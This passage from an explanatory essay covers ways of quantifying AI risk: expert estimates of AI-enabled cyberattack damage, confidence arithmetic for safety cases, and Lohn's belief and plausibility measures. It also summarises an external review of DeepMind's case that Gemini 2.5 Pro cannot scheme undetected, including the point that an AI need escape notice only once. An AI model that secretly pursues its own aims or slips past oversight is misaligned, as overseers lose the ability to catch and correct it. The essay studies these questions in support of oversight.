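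The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the starting value. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Experts whose best guesses were far from everyone else's should usually have reported wider ranges, but some did this much more than others.

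In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for phishing. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the damage seemed to fall. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead or slow down these attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than those for attacks without AI, and this lowers the average even if the attackers become more effective. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

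average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an attack without AI does between $1 million and $50 million of damage, and most likely $2 million, the average is $9.8 million. If a simulated expert then thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $2.5 million but gives a range of only $1 million to $4 million, the average falls to $2.5 million. AI appears to have cut the damage by three quarters, although the expert thought it would make a typical attack more damaging.

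Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions but think the results can help set priorities. Comparisons are usually more reliable than absolute figures, as they were for reactors. Here, though, narrowing the ranges affected some scenarios much more than others, so it could also change their ranking. The AI systems in the study also predate the OpenAI models that broke through AISI's simulated company network.

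The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and they leave out improvements in defense. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards. The chance that oversight bodies miss a danger could be included in a similar way. For a dangerous model that would cause $100 million of damage a year, a 1% chance that three bodies all miss the danger gives an expected damage of $1 million a year, and a 5% chance gives $5 million. If the $100 million estimate is also uncertain by a factor of ten, the expected damage is uncertain by a factor of 50.

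### Can anyone disprove "significantly"?

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates with wide uncertainty are still better than vague words. An analyst who predicts that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime can claim success after almost any increase. But if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly statistics don't change, researchers have good reason to review the model. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues add that specific figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, their comparison of human and simulated experts found that the two groups disagreed about quantities rather than probabilities.

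The test against yearly statistics is difficult because companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and sources give very different values for the same statistic. If damage stayed flat, a defender of the model could also say that companies had improved their security, which was outside the model's predictions. Downer described similar excuses for reactor estimates. Researchers would need to agree beforehand on a data source and on how to allow for better defenses.

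An analyst can also make a word testable by defining it. If "significantly" means "at least twice as much," a 20% increase disproves the prediction. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others that partly does this. It gives each harmful scenario one of ten levels. The levels combine verbal degrees of severity, from "marginal" to "globally catastrophic," with defined probability bands that span orders of magnitude.

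A band of 1% to 10% might suit the three oversight bodies, whose chance of a joint miss is 1.07% if the beta factor is 0.1 and 5.01% if it is 0.5. Two assessors who disagree about the beta factor could therefore agree on the band. A regulator who would accept a 1% chance but not a 5% chance would still have to ask for more evidence.

### How sure is the argument?

Some developers are starting to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim is usually verbal, such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." A decision-maker may want to know how likely this claim is to be true, which differs from the probability of harm. Similarly, if a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% measures how reliable those predictions are rather than how often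 the sun shines.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate this kind of confidence for a small part of a safety case. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring that detects the attack within one day, staff who update the safety case within the next five, and a shutdown within one more. Each of these three claims needs evidence and an argument that the evidence is good enough. The seventh and last component is an argument that the three claims together are sufficient.

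If the components are independent, the confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each. To reach 95% overall, the developer needs about 99.3% in every component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, and a complete safety case is much larger. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93%. (Barrett and his co-author Alejandro Tlaie also worked on the cyber risk models, so these doubts don't come from people who oppose numbers in general.)

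Independence is doubtful here too, because the same team and budget may support all three claims. But correlation has the opposite effect from the one it has for oversight bodies, because a safety case works only if every component holds. If the components tend to hold or fail together, the whole case is more likely to hold than multiplying their probabilities would give. With 95% confidence in each of seven components, the product is 70%, but the probability that all seven hold could be anywhere from 65% to 95%, depending on how the failures overlap.

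This arithmetic can reward careless work. A team that adds a claim it had overlooked must multiply by another number below 1, so its confidence falls even though its argument is more complete. A team that never noticed the gap would report a higher figure. Barrett and colleagues note that the method allows manual adjustments to correct for this, but they worry that these adjustments are subjective and hard for others to reproduce.

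They nevertheless found that trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety case, because the team has to list the doubts about each component and judge how much each one matters. The team can then start with the doubts that are likely to be justified, would do the most damage to the argument and take little effort to settle. They also recommend that people outside the company help look for doubts, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

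### Human oversight in DeepMind's safety case

Six outside reviewers carried out such a search on the published safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. To do so, the model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and DeepMind's tests suggest that it doesn't have both abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the argument's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests.

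The reviewers' most important objection for AI oversight is to DeepMind's premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind argued that companies' supervision had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their employers, so an AI under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind described its support for the premise as "threat modelling and examples," but the reviewers found neither a formal threat model nor a worked example, and concluded that the premise was an intuitive analogy.

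They also found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a mistake in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Access to an important system and a single failure of controls were enough to cause both incidents, without any stealth.

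The second example is weaker than the first. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm," so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both events were also accidents, not sabotage. But they show that one change can do great damage before anyone stops it, and an AI that needs to escape notice only once may not need to be exceptionally good at stealth.

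The reviewers reached this objection by asking what evidence supported the premise, without estimating a probability. A number would have added little, because if DeepMind had stated 99% confidence that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, it would have based the figure on the same analogy. Asking for the data behind the 99% might still have exposed the gap sooner, since a percentage naturally prompts the question of how often oversight has failed.

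Two of the reviewers also tried a formal method to weigh how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the results directly useful. Barrett and colleagues had a similar experience with confidence estimates. However, both projects came from the same AI governance group, Arcadia Impact, so the two findings are not fully independent.

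Undefined terms made the safety case hard to assess throughout the review. It covered "internal deployment," but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model. A probability of severe harm would have been meaningless until DeepMind at least defined "internal deployment."

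### A die with three hidden faces

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability hides the difference between evidence and ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three faces. One has a star, and two are blank. He distinguishes three questions about the next roll:

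| Question | Answer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? ("belief") | 1/6 | One face definitely has a star |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | 1/3 | One of the three visible faces has a star |
| How far does the evidence leave a star possible? ("plausibility") | 4/6 | Only two faces definitely have no star |

Belief and plausibility come from evidence theory, an established branch of mathematics. The gap between them, here 3/6, measures ignorance. If someone turned the die over and showed the other three faces, the gap would fall to zero and all three answers would be the same.

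Lohn applies this to a study in which people worried about AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, while skeptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. He divides each group's view into evidence for, evidence against and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability is the evidence for divided by the sum of the evidence for and against. In principle, both groups could therefore see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and still reach these different probabilities.

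| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

On these figures, the groups would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that this was their real disagreement. The study's participants gave different reasons for their views, which suggests that they also differed about the evidence for a catastrophe. Researchers would have to ask them directly to find out, so Lohn recommends that whenever policymakers ask for a probability, they also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

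The same questions would help with the three oversight bodies. Suppose an assessor lists 100 kinds of danger, all equally likely. In joint tests, at least one body catches 60 of them, and all three miss one. Nobody has tested the other 39. The belief that all three will miss a danger is 1%, the probability is 1 in 61, or 1.6%, and the plausibility is 40%. If the bodies are then tested on 20 more dangers and catch them all, the probability falls only to 1.2%, but the plausibility falls to 20%. A developer that published only the probability would get almost no credit for the extra testing, and readers of the first result wouldn't know that 39 dangers remained untested.

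The weak point is the list of possible dangers, because nobody knows how many kinds an AI model could present, whereas a die is known to have six faces. Assessors can't count a danger as untested if they never thought of it, so their true ignorance is larger than the figure. For extinction, there is nothing to count, so the amount of ignorance is itself a guess. Lohn agrees that policymakers should be as skeptical of these numbers as of experts' probabilities, and he notes that analysts have had much less practice estimating ignorance than estimating probabilities.

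Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%, because each adds some evidence for it and neither has any against. If they instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, the combined belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. The analyst's assumptions can therefore change the answer tenfold.

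People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same ignorance. Lohn expects high plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively, while Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't restrict AI development when nobody can justify the estimates. In the example with 100 dangers, a rule that blocks release only if the belief in a joint miss exceeds 5% would allow the model's release, but a rule that requires the plausibility to be below 5% would block it, even after the 20 extra tests.
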